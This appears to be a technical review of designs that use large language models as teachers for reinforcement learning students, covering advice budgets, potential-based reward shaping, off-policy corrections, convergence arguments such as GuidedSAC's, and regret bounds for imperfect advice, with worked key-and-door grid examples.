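# Large language models as teachers for reinforcement learning agents: designs and evidence

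## How a reinforcement learning student learns, and where a teacher can step in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have used the method to play Atari games and Go and to control robots, but it needs a great deal of experience, especially when rewards are rare. Adding a teacher to guide the learning agent, called the student, can shorten training. The teacher used to be a person or another trained agent. More recently, researchers have used large language models, which are neural networks with billions of parameters trained on very large collections of text.

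The DoorKey-8x8 grid world, described in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), illustrates the parts of the problem. Two rooms with a wall between them form a square six cells wide. The student starts in the first room, where a key lies somewhere on the floor. It must fetch the key, unlock the door to the second room and reach a goal tile there. Only the goal tile gives a reward, of 1. A reward that arrives this rarely is called a sparse reward. The layout changes at random with each episode, or attempt at the task. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) uses a similar grid and also gives no reward for the key or the door.

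At each step the student observes a state s, which consists of its own position and direction, the layout of the grid, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. It then chooses an action a. Five actions are enough here: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up and open. The environment returns a reward r and a new state s′. The student's policy π(a | s), usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state.

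Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a student that reaches the goal on its 20th step has a return of 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83, measured from the start. If it reaches the goal on the 40th step, the return falls to about 0.68, so discounting alone makes a short route better than a long one.

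The algorithms rely mainly on two further quantities. The action value Q(s, a) is the return the student can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the difference between that return and V(s), the policy's average return from the same state. For example, when the student is at the door with the key, opening the door might have an expected return of 0.9, while the current policy averages 0.6 from that state. Opening the door then has an advantage of 0.3.

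### Learning from values and learning from policy gradients

A value-based learner estimates Q and then mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the best-known example, the deep Q-network (DQN). The student explores with the ε-greedy rule, acting at random with a small probability ε and otherwise taking the action with the highest estimate. It stores every step (s, a, r, s′) in a replay memory. For each update, it draws a random batch of stored steps, computes a target y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) over the next actions a′, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error (y − Q(s, a))². Later versions stabilize learning by computing the target with a separate copy of the network that changes only periodically. On the key-and-door task, the reward from the first success directly affects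 only the estimate for the last step onto the goal tile. Further updates carry the value back to the doorway, then to the door, and finally to the key.

A policy-gradient learner adjusts the action probabilities directly. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a widely used algorithm of this kind, PPO. The student plays for a fixed number of steps and then estimates the advantage of each action it took: the discounted rewards that followed, plus the predicted value of the state where the segment stopped, minus the predicted V(s). The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. To keep one batch of data from changing the policy too much, PPO tracks the ratio ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s) and maximises the average of

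min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ)A ),

where the clip function holds the ratio within a margin δ, say 0.2. Once a good action has become 1.2 times as likely as before, making it likelier still brings no further gain. The clipping matters a good deal. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with it and −0.39 with no limit on the update at all. After several passes over the batch, the student collects fresh data with its new policy.

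### Why random exploration fails when reward is sparse

Both algorithms need the student to find a reward by chance before they can learn the task. Until the first success, every reward in DQN's replay memory is zero, so the targets contain no information about the task. In PPO, returns of zero produce advantages near zero, which give the update no useful signal.

A student can wait a very long time for its first reward. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) calculates this wait for a chain of states in which one of two actions moves the student forward, the other ends the episode, and only the last state gives a reward. Until its first success, the student can only choose at random, so a chain that needs n correct choices takes 2ⁿ episodes on average to produce a reward, or about a million episodes for 20 choices.

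Mistakes matter less in the grid than in the chain because a wrong turn does not end the episode, but the grid still has bottlenecks. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that the pick-up action has an effect only in the few states where the student is correctly placed in front of the key, and that the action that opens the door works in exactly one state. A random policy has to perform both actions successfully, in the right order, and then find the goal before time runs out.

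Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) give a more general account in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. They characterise a task by its "myopic exploration gap", which is how much another policy outperforms the student's current one, scaled down by how rarely the student's random actions reach the states where the difference shows. The number of episodes the student may spend on a poor policy grows with the inverse square of this gap. In the worst case, with A actions and episodes of H steps, that number grows on the order of (A/ε)ᴴ.

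ε-greedy exploration still does well on many tasks, and the same quantity explains why. The gap is large wherever a slightly different policy already earns more, so the student can improve by small steps. The key-and-door task has no such steps, because a policy that picks up the key and then wanders scores the same as one that never finds the key.

### Teaching under an advice budget

A teacher can supply the successes that random exploration fails to find. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) set out the framework that most later work follows. A teacher agent that has already mastered the task watches a student learn it, seeing each state the student reaches and each action it takes. In at most n of those states, the teacher may tell the student which action its own policy would choose. The number n is the advice budget. Torrey and Taylor limited advice mainly because human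 students have little patience and some settings restrict communication. They added that too much advice could hinder a student that differs greatly from its teacher.

The student takes the suggested action, observes the result and updates as usual, so it learns from advice as it would from a good action it happened to try while exploring. The teacher and student only need to share the same set of actions, and can use different algorithms and different descriptions of the state. Torrey and Taylor started the students' Q estimates low. This mattered because a student with high initial estimates keeps trying actions it has not yet taken, and so puts off repeating the ones the teacher suggested.

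The simplest rule is early advising, in which the teacher uses its whole budget on the first n states. If the key-and-door task takes 20 steps, a competent teacher with a budget of 20 can guide the student from start to goal once, so the student sees its first reward in its first episode. Scattered hints would be much less likely to do this. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise argues that a student with a deep network is more likely to reach the critical states deep in a task if it follows the teacher without a break.

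Importance advising saves the budget for states where the choice of action makes a large difference. The teacher computes

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

over the available actions, using its own fully trained Q, and advises only when I(s) reaches a threshold t. This suits a game like Pac-Man, where one wrong move can end the episode. It suits the key-and-door task badly. With γ = 0.99, a wrong turn right in front of the goal costs two steps and lowers the return by about 0.02, and a wrong turn 20 steps from the goal lowers it by about 0.016. Hardly any state stands out. Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, expect the rule to carry over poorly to tasks of this sort, where the student can undo almost any mistake.

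Another difficulty, which Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) point out in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, is that the teacher's Q(s, a) is accurate only if the student goes on to follow the teacher's policy. A novice that gets one hint usually goes back to its own policy, which early in training is very different from the teacher's. An action with a high value for the teacher may therefore be worth little to the student.

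Mistake correcting adds a second condition to importance advising. The student announces the action it intends to take, and the teacher gives advice only if it would choose a different one. Where announcements are impractical, the teacher can try to predict the student's action from past behaviour, a variant that Torrey and Taylor call predictive advising.

Torrey and Taylor compared the rules in Pac-Man with an advice budget of 1,000, about half the number of steps in a single well-played episode, while the students trained for 1,000 episodes. Each learning curve averaged at least 30 training runs. Students with a simple description of the state gained a lot even from early advising. Students with a richer description can reach higher scores but have a harder policy to learn. Early advising made no significant difference for them, but the more selective rules did. Mistake correcting beat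 importance advising throughout. The selective rules' margin over early advising may come partly from tuning, since Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pair of agents and reported the best, while early advising has no threshold. The differences were smaller in Mountain Car, an easier task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way up a hill.

Weak teachers, which had only the simple description, still helped students with the richer one as long as the teachers used mistake correcting or predictive advising. Those students went on to outscore their teachers. None of the mismatched teachers did harm. However, all of these teachers were trained agents, and the best of their kind.

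In all these rules the teacher decides when to give advice, so it has to watch every step until the budget runs out. Researchers call this teacher-initiated advice. With student-initiated advice, the student decides when to ask, and the teacher only has to look at the states the student asks about. Amir and colleagues tested several triggers for asking: a large spread in the student's Q estimates (the state seems important), a small spread (the student cannot tell the actions apart), or a state unlike any the student has visited.

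After 200 episodes of teaching in Pac-Man, students under teacher-initiated mistake correcting averaged 3,056 points, against 2,688 for the next best rule. But the teacher had to examine about 72,000 states, compared with at most about 6,400 under the student-initiated rules. A combined scheme, in which the student asks for advice when a state seems important and the teacher then decides whether to answer, matched the higher score with only about a tenth fewer states to examine. The saving was larger when students had trained longer on their own beforehand.

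Student-initiated rules work poorly at the start of training, when the student needs help most. On the key-and-door task, an untrained student's Q estimates are all close to zero, so their spread is small. A student that asks for help when the spread is small will ask at every step, and one that asks when the spread is large will never ask. Amir and colleagues avoided the problem by letting their students train for 100 episodes before teaching began.

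Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, observe that a student that asks for advice only in unfamiliar states stops asking as its policy settles, even if that policy is poor and the teacher has only just become available. They instead measure how new a state is by counting only the states in which the student has already received advice.

### Five places where guidance can enter

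Besides naming an action, a teacher can give the student reward signals, Q-values or recorded experience, according to the review of teaching between agents in *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castagna, 2025). A teacher can intervene at five points in the student's learning loop on the key-and-door task.

**The chosen action.** The teacher can replace the student's move or rule out some moves, such as "open" when no door is in front of the student. This works well with DQN, which can learn about the best policy from steps that another policy chose. PPO needs more care because its ratio ρ assumes that the old policy picked the action. If the teacher picked it, the calculation is wrong unless the designer corrects for this.

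The teacher can add to the reward, for example by giving 0.1 when the student picks up the key and another 0.1 when it opens the door. This is called reward shaping, and it rewards intermediate steps that the task itself does not. It can also change what the student learns to do. If the grid lets the student put the key down again, the student may learn to keep picking it up for the first bonus and never go near the door. Some forms of shaping provably avoid this problem.

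The teacher can supply training data by playing the task itself and recording demonstrations, which are sequences of states and actions. Adding these to DQN's replay memory gives it successful episodes to learn from at the first update. The designer can also use them for a warm start, training the student's network on them before it learns from its own experience.

The training **loss** can include an imitation term, which penalises the student for differing from the teacher's choice a_T. A common form is L = L_RL + λ · (−log π(a_T | s)), where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss and λ sets the teacher's weight. The student still chooses its own actions, and the teacher influences it through the update. The designer can anneal λ, reducing it step by step to zero, so that the student is eventually free to depart from the teacher.

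**The student's input.** The teacher can write a hint, such as "fetch the key", which the student receives along with the state, so its policy becomes π(a | s, hint). The student then learns from reward how much to use the hint. A student trained this way may still need the teacher after training, whereas the other four methods produce a policy that can run alone.

### What changes when the teacher is a language model

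Torrey and Taylor's teacher had to master the task before it could teach, which makes little sense if the aim is to avoid the effort of learning the task. A language model doesn't need this training. It has learned from text that keys open locked doors, and it can read a description of a grid it has never seen and propose a next step. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists the abilities that make this possible: following written instructions, learning a task from examples in the prompt, and reasoning in steps.

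Everything else about the exchange gets harder because someone has to describe the state in words and the model replies in words. A reply such as "Go and get the key" is not one of the five actions, so a program has to translate it into moves or restrict the model to a fixed list of answers. The program also needs a rule for replies that don't match anything on the list.

Each request to the model also takes time. PPO's robot experiments in 2017 ran for a million steps per task. At one request per step and one second per request, the requests in a single run of that length would take more than eleven days.

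When the teacher is a language model, an advice budget has to limit queries. In the 2013 framework, the budget limited advice, and the teacher could watch the student without using it up. Mistake correcting would save no queries with a language model, because it would have to query the model at every step to find out whether its advice differs from the student's action. Importance advising relies on a Q-function trained for the task, which a language model does not have. Student-initiated rules are a better fit, since the student can evaluate its own uncertainty without a query.

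The teacher's skill at the task also matters. Torrey and Taylor trained several agents and chose the one with the highest average score as the teacher. A designer who uses a language model usually has no such score for the task. The model may correctly explain what a key is for but still get wrong which way the student is facing.

Surveys sort the literature by what the language model contributes. Cao and colleagues distinguish four roles. An information processor turns observations or instructions into a form that the student can use more easily. A reward designer scores behaviour directly or writes the code of a reward function. A decision-maker proposes actions or narrows the choice, and a generator simulates experience or explains the student's policy. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024) has three classes: work that uses reinforcement learning to improve a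 language model, work that uses a language model to help train another agent, and systems that combine the two without either training the other. It divides the second class by whether the language model supplies the reward, the goal or the policy. Neither scheme matches the five entry points exactly. For example, Cao and colleagues' decision-makers include both a model that overrides the student's action and a model whose choices enter only through an imitation loss. A wrong answer from the first changes what the student experiences, while one from the second changes only what the student learns from that experience.

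## What theory guarantees about following a teacher

A language model's advice is sometimes wrong, so a designer needs to know whether bad advice can make the student's final policy worse or only slow its learning. That depends on where the advice enters the learning loop. The strongest guarantee is for advice given as extra reward.

### Extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add one particular kind of shaping reward to any task without changing which policy is optimal. The designer first assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

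F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The proof adds up the extra reward over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, discounting each step as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the final state has potential zero, or the task goes on so long that γᵀ vanishes, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The student's actions can't affect this term because s₀ is the state it starts in. Shaping therefore lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action a, which leaves the best action unchanged.

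A simplified key-and-door task shows the difference from an ordinary bonus. The student stands beside the key, with the door within reach, and can pick up or drop the key. Opening the door gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for each pickup. Picking up the key and then opening the door is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Picking up the key on every second step and dropping it in between is worth 0.5 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …), or about 2.63, so the best policy is to keep picking up and dropping the key forever.

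Now suppose the potential is 0.5 while the student holds the key and 0 otherwise. Picking up the key gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and dropping it one step later gives −0.5, so the discounted total is 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. Picking up the key and then opening the door gives a return of 0.45 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9, the same as without shaping.

Small mistakes break the cancellation. If the designer forgets the γ and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward, the juggler gains 0.05 per cycle. Leaving a potential of 0.5 on a final state rewards the student for finishing there, even if it failed the task while holding the key.

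Ng and colleagues also showed that this form is necessary, because any other added reward can make a suboptimal policy look best in some task unless the designer knows more about the task. They traced several well-known failures of shaping to rewards of other forms. In one, a student learning to ride a bicycle to a goal collected its extra reward by riding in a loop.

A language model can supply the potential by scoring how promising each state is. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) does this with scores between 0 and 1. It notes that the theorem doesn't cover Text2Reward and Eureka, which use a general reward function instead, so a bad output from the language model can change the optimal policy in those systems. It also treats the guarantee as lost once more than about 1% of the scores are malformed or out of range. Inconsistent scores cause problems too, because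 the terms no longer cancel. If the model scores the same state 0.5 when the student enters and 0.3 when the student leaves, a discounted 0.2 stays in the return. Storing the score and reusing it avoids this.

A potential that depends only on the state cannot encode advice about a particular action, such as "open the door now". Look-ahead advice, an extension from 2003, lets the potential depend on the action as well. The extra reward becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. The intermediate terms still cancel in the discounted sum, but Q(s, a) now falls by Φ(s, a). This differs between actions, so the student has to add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses an action.

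Suppose that opening the door is worth 0.9 and turning away 0.7, but the language model wrongly recommends turning away, which gets a potential of 0.5. Both learned values start at zero, so the totals are 0 for opening and 0.5 for turning away, and the student follows the bad advice. With experience, the learned values approach 0.9 for opening and 0.2 for turning away. Adding the potential back gives totals of 0.9 and 0.7, so the student opens the door.

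The bad advice in this example acts like a wrong first guess. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for potentials over states, shaping only changes the student's initial guess. A student whose Q estimates start at the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping reward, and for a broad class of policies the two also behave identically. The potential therefore determines how close the student starts to the true values, and the student has to unlearn any errors in it.

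*Enhancing Q-Learning with Large Language Model Heuristics* (2024) puts the language model's values directly into the Q-function, at any point in training. It reports that the student recovers from wrong values within a finite number of steps. This rules out permanent damage, but recovery could still take longer than the training run.

### Learning from actions that someone else chose

With shaping, the student still chooses every action itself. When the teacher chooses some of them, the learning algorithm matters a great deal.

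Q-learning can use the teacher's steps as they are. Its target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), depends on what the environment did after action a in state s, not on who chose the action. Algorithms with this property are called off-policy. A student that keeps a separate Q estimate for every state and action converges to the optimal values if it keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its learning rate suitably. A teacher that controls every move violates the first condition, because the student never sees what the alternatives lead to.

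Policy-gradient learners such as PPO are on-policy, meaning that they average their updates over actions drawn from the student's own policy. Each action contributes its advantage times the direction that makes the action more likely. Suppose the student is at the door with the key and opens it with probability 0.02, while the language model teacher always says "open". Opening should have a weight of 0.02 in the average, but if the learner treats the teacher's actions as its own, opening gets a weight of 1, fifty times too much.

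The teacher's help also distorts the returns. If the student wanders off and the teacher then steers it back to the goal, the high return that follows makes the wandering look like a good move, even though the student would not have reached the goal without the teacher. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas described the reverse problem, in which a teacher overrates an action because it assumes that it will also make the moves that follow.

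Importance weighting is the standard correction. The learner multiplies each step by π(a | s)/μ(a | s), where μ is the probability with which the guided behaviour picks the action. In the door example, this restores the weight of 0.02. However, importance weighting cannot supply information about actions that the teacher never takes. The weights also multiply along an episode. If the student gave each of 20 advised actions a probability of 0.2, the combined weight is 0.2²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴, and the successful episode contributes almost nothing. Designers therefore often clip the weights, which limits their variance but reintroduces some of the bias.

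*When Does External Guidance Help LLM Reasoning?* (2026) analyses this trade-off for students that are themselves language models. Its theory assumes that the guidance stays within a fixed divergence δ of the student's policy throughout training, and that the mean squared size of the gradient estimate has an upper limit that grows with δ². The analysis therefore covers guidance fairly close to what the student would do anyway, but a novice facing a sparse reward needs a teacher that acts quite differently.

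The learner can also treat teacher and student as a single mixed policy. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) derive the resulting gradient in *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*. The student's network doesn't affect the teacher's actions, so steps the teacher fully controls drop out of the update. This removes the bias, but the student learns nothing directly from the advised actions and may stay unreliable in the states where it needed help. Ma and colleagues note that the usual remedy is an imitation loss on those steps. Returns on the remaining steps still depend partly on the teacher, so the update improves the pair's joint performance, which may differ from the student's performance alone.

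### The convergence argument behind GuidedSAC

Ma and colleagues avoid the masking problem by building their own system, GuidedSAC, on soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC is an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions such as joint movements, and it adds a bonus for keeping the policy random. In GuidedSAC, one language model decides whether to intervene and another writes a short control program that corrects the student's actions. The paper offers a proof that the student still converges to the optimal policy. The proof describes the guided behaviour as

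π̃(a | s) = g(s) π_I(a | s) + (1 − g(s)) π(a | s),

where π is the student's policy, π_I is the policy with the teacher's intervention, and the gate g(s) is 1 when the teacher intervenes and 0 when it does not.

The first lemma shows that the learner's estimates of Q(s, a) approach the true values of the guided behaviour π̃. The learner repeatedly replaces each estimate with the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state under π̃. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, less than a tenth of the original error is left after 22 rounds.

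The second lemma is that the student's new policy does at least as well as the old guided behaviour in every state: V_new(s) ≥ V_π̃(s). The new policy is the candidate that best fits the values just learned, with more probability on actions of higher value. The old guided behaviour is also a candidate, so the new policy fits those values at least as well. Applying this comparison at every later step gives the inequality.

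The theorem also assumes that guidance never lowers the student's expected return from any state, so V_π̃(s) ≥ V_π(s) for every s. Each new policy is then at least as good as the old guided behaviour, which is at least as good as the old student. The student's values therefore never fall, and because they have an upper limit, they converge. The printed proof concludes that the limit is optimal without justifying that step, though the usual argument for SAC can supply the justification. The resulting policy is optimal for SAC's own objective, which includes a bonus for randomness.

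The guarantee depends on the assumption, which Ma and colleagues call reasonable because "we can always choose not to intervene" when the student is good enough. A teacher that never intervenes does satisfy it, so a suitable gate always exists, but the language model still has to find one. To do so, it must know in each state whether its help would raise the student's return, and with that knowledge there would be little left to learn. In GuidedSAC, the language model decides whether to intervene from a replay of recent behaviour, and its decision holds for a fixed window (1,000 steps on the humanoid task), whatever states the student reaches.

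Suppose that at the locked door the student's expected return is 0.3 alone and 0.9 with help. Next to the goal, it is 1.0 alone and only 0.6 with help, because the teacher misreads which way the student is facing. A window that covers both states raises the average return but still violates the assumption. Next to the goal, the second lemma guarantees only that the new policy's value will be at least 0.6, so the student could get worse there.

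Guidance may lower performance even if the teacher is better than the student wherever it intervenes. Suppose the student's own plan is worth 0.3 in some state, and the teacher starts on a route worth 0.9 if it stays in control. If the teacher's control ends halfway and the student gets lost, the guided behaviour is worth 0. Ma and colleagues overlook this case in their proposition on faster learning, because in the proof they value an intervention as if the teacher would stay in control permanently. A sound condition is that the teacher's action has a non-negative advantage under the student's own policy, meaning that it gives at least as high an expected return as following that policy, even if the student makes every later decision.

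The second lemma also has a weak point. In ordinary SAC, the old policy is always among the candidates because the network has just produced it. But in GuidedSAC, a control program produces part of the old behaviour, so the student's network may be unable to represent that behaviour.

The implemented GuidedSAC also differs from the algorithm in the proof, so the theorem does not directly apply to it. Like ordinary off-policy SAC, it evaluates the student's own policy instead of the guided mixture, but its replay memory contains both the student's and the teacher's steps. This probably makes it safer than the theorem suggests, because the teacher's later interventions no longer inflate the value estimates. On the humanoid task, the guided student at first improved more slowly than plain SAC, which Ma and colleagues attribute to its inability to keep its balance even with help.

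### What annealing does and does not guarantee

If a designer cannot tell when to stop intervening, the simplest option is to anneal the teacher's influence to zero. The student then optimises only the task's own reward, so an algorithm that converges to the optimum from any starting point will still do so. Tabular Q-learning with continued exploration is one such algorithm, and a bad teacher can only delay its convergence.

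A penalty for departing from the teacher can permanently bias the student if its weight never falls to zero. A common penalty is λ times the KL divergence between the student's policy and the teacher's, which measures how much their action probabilities differ. For a single decision, the policy that best balances value against this penalty gives each action a probability proportional to π_T(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where π_T is the teacher's policy. Suppose opening the door is worth 0.9 and turning away 0.8, but the teacher turns away with probability 0.99. With λ = 0.1, the student opens the door less than 3% of the time, however long it trains, while with λ = 0.01 it opens the door more than 99% of the time. The student's preference switches at a λ of about 0.022. This threshold depends on the gap between the two actions' values, which the designer does not know in advance.

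Annealing the teacher's influence to zero does not undo the effects of earlier teaching either. An untrained student that chooses randomly among five actions opens the door 20% of the time when it has the chance. If a bad teacher has reduced that to 0.1%, the student is 200 times less likely to discover the reward than if it had never had a teacher. A policy-gradient student with a sparse reward may then not recover before training ends.

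Theory does give a good reason to reduce the teacher's influence over time. Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor (2016), in *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings*, analyse a student that follows a mixture, with weight β on the teacher and 1 − β on a policy learned from the data so far. They measure regret, which is the total reward the student loses during training compared with an optimal policy. Their bound multiplies the regret bound of the unaided algorithm by

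1 − β + cβ,

where c is the teacher's regret divided by that of the unaided algorithm. With β = 0.5, a good teacher with c = 0.2 cuts the bound to 60%, while a bad one with c = 3 doubles it.

The ratio c grows with the length of training if the teacher is fixed and has even a small flaw. Such a teacher loses a little on every step, whereas the unaided algorithm in this analysis has regret that grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If a teacher loses 0.01 per step and a learner's regret is 5√T after T steps, then at 10,000 steps the teacher has lost 100 and the learner 500, so c is 0.2. They break even at 250,000 steps, and after a million steps c is 2. Any imperfect teacher thus becomes a bad one if the student follows it for long enough. Zhan and colleagues likewise warn that high-quality advice can do harm once the student can outperform it.

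They recommend decaying β exponentially, but their theorem provides little information about that schedule. The theorem sets β to the smallest weight used in any phase of training, so when the schedule ends near zero, the factor is close to 1 and the bound shows almost no benefit. The smallest weight is also the wrong one to use for a bad teacher, which does the most damage in the phases when the student relies on it most. The analysis supports handing over control at some point but doesn't show when.

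### How much imperfect advice can help

Regret bounds can also show which kinds of error matter. In *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, Golowich and Moitra (2021) give the student a prediction of the optimal Q-value for every state and action before it starts. They ask when these predictions reduce regret below the best possible without advice, which grows as √(H²SAT) for S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and T steps in total.

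The number of correct predictions a teacher makes is a poor guide to how much it helps the student. Golowich and Moitra consider a choice among A actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the others give slightly less, 1 − Δ. A teacher that predicts 1 − Δ for every action is wrong only about the best one, but its predictions don't identify that action. The student's regret is still of order A/Δ, the same as without advice. If the teacher's one mistake is about an inferior action instead, the regret falls to about 1/Δ. With 100 actions, that is roughly a hundredfold reduction in regret for the same number of errors.

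Advice is useful if the teacher does not underestimate the best action in any state. Golowich and Moitra call such predictions a distillation of the true values. The size of the "fooling set" then replaces the term SA in the regret bound. This set is roughly the cases in which the teacher wrongly rates an action at least as high as the best one. The student can test an overrated action and drop it, but it may never try an underrated one. This suggests that when a language model narrows the student's choices, including a few bad actions is safer than leaving out the right one.

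An algorithm has no way to check beforehand whether its predictions meet this condition. Golowich and Moitra's algorithm has a parameter between 0 and 1 that controls how much it explores before it relies on the predictions. Lowering the parameter from 1 to 0.01 cuts one part of the regret bound for good predictions to a tenth, but makes the bound for arbitrary predictions ten times larger. The regret still grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step goes to zero even if the predictions are worthless.

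This protection depends on the student also seeing the task's true reward. If the student has only the teacher's judgements, errors can be permanent. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) studies students that learn from comparisons between behaviours and proves a lower bound on regret. If the feedback is wrong by a constant amount per episode on average, then in the worst case every algorithm has regret proportional to the number of episodes, and more training does not help unless the errors become rarer as it goes on.

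For advice from a language model in particular, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *How Can LLM Guide RL?*, analyse an algorithm called LINVIT. It counts transitions to build a model of the environment, adds a bonus for uncertain actions, and subtracts a KL penalty for departing from the language model's policy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of episodes needed to get within α of the optimal return is proportional to the KL divergence D between the optimal policy and the language model's. The formula in their theorem omits D, but it follows from the proof, which gives a number of order

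D · H⁶SA⁴/α²,

apart from logarithms.

If only one action is right in each state, D is the sum of log(1/p) over the steps of the optimal route, where p is the probability that the language model gives to the right action. On a 20-step route, a model that always gives the right action a probability of 0.9 has a D of about 2.1. Guessing among five actions gives about 32, so the bound with the model is fifteen times smaller. A single step where the model gives the right action a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9, which more than triples D. If the probability is zero, D is infinite and the guarantee disappears. A teacher that replies with a single action and no probabilities therefore loses the guarantee if it makes one mistake on the route, unless the designer spreads some probability over the other actions.

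The theorem does not show that LINVIT learns faster than an unaided student. For a small grid with 500 states, 5 actions, episodes of 20 steps and α = 0.1, the constants in the proof give a bound of more than 10¹⁸ episodes, even with the good language model. Golowich and Moitra quote a best possible regret without advice that corresponds to about H³SA/α² episodes, or two billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. LINVIT's bound may be very loose. The theorem shows that LINVIT's guarantee improves with a better teacher, but for any realistic teacher that guarantee is weaker than the one available without a teacher. Zhang and colleagues' experiments don't show whether LINVIT learns faster, because they use a simplified method that searches ahead through the language model's suggestions and leaves out the uncertainty bonus.

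### From tables to neural networks

Most of these results apply to a student that stores a separate value for each state and action. A neural network shares its weights across states, so updating on advice in one state also changes the student's estimates in states where it received none. Wiewiora's equivalence requires setting each starting value independently, which a network does not allow. Q-learning with a network can also diverge, and it tends to overestimate actions that appear rarely in its data. When a teacher always takes the same route, the data contains few examples of other actions.

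Even the shaping theorem is less useful when training is finite. Potential-based reward doesn't change the optimal policy, but the student may still be far from that policy after a million steps. Its progress depends on the potential, and the theorem holds for any potential, including one that leads the student away from the key.

*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) tries to provide a guarantee that holds in a working system. The student executes an advised action only if a cautious estimate of its value is within a small tolerance of the most optimistic estimate for any action. Total regret is at most the student's own regret plus the tolerances on the advised steps and a small allowance for failed estimates.

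A bound on the learner's regret when it learns alone may not hold once it receives advice, because advice changes which states it visits. Shihab and colleagues have to assume that the bound survives this change in data, a condition they call intervention stability. They checked this on a simple chain of states. The learner satisfied the required inequality, but its regret grew almost in proportion to time, faster than when it learned alone.

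They then tested the system with two small language models in BabyAI, a family of grid worlds with written instructions. The system queries the language model only if the predicted benefit, minus a margin for error, exceeds the cost. The margin required by their theorem was about 2.14, more than any advice could be worth, so the system with the guarantee never queried the model and performed exactly like the unaided student. A smaller margin, set from calibration data and not covered by the theorem, raised the average return on one task by about 0.03 over 20 seeds and made no measurable difference on the other.

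## Experiments in which the language model suggests actions

Advice in a proof is simply an action, but in an experiment it also depends on the prompt, the program that reads the model's reply and the rule for how closely the student follows the advice. Any of these can introduce errors that have little to do with the model's competence at the task.

### From a state to a prompt, and from a reply to a move

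*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Convergence using Pre-trained Large Language Models as Tutors* (Toral and Lazebnik, 2025) uses language models to teach reinforcement learning agents to play Blackjack, Connect Four and Snake. For each game, a fixed system message tells the model that it is teaching such an agent, explains what the observations contain and gives a numbered list of possible actions. At every query, a function written for that game describes the current state. For Snake, it prints the 10 × 10 grid, with 1 for the food and −1 for the snake, then states the row and column of the snake's head and the food in words. The model must put the number of its chosen action between two tags so that the program can find it. The prompt contains no worked examples.

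If the program finds no action in a reply, or finds something other than a whole number, it plays a random move. If the suggested move is illegal, the program queries the model again until it gets a legal one. The random moves add noise that a more careful rule would avoid. In BabyAI, Shihab and colleagues treat an unreadable reply as no advice, so the student's own action stands and the bad reply wastes only the query.

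Querying the model at every step is slow, so several designers ask it for a program instead of a move. Kadkol and Wong (2026) do this with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for grid worlds with keys and doors in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*. The model first writes small functions that each check one fact about the student's view, such as whether the cell ahead contains a key. It then writes an ordered list of rules that use these facts to choose a move. A person watches the program play and describes any failure to the model, which revises the rules. The simplest task needed no revisions, and the longest needed about six.

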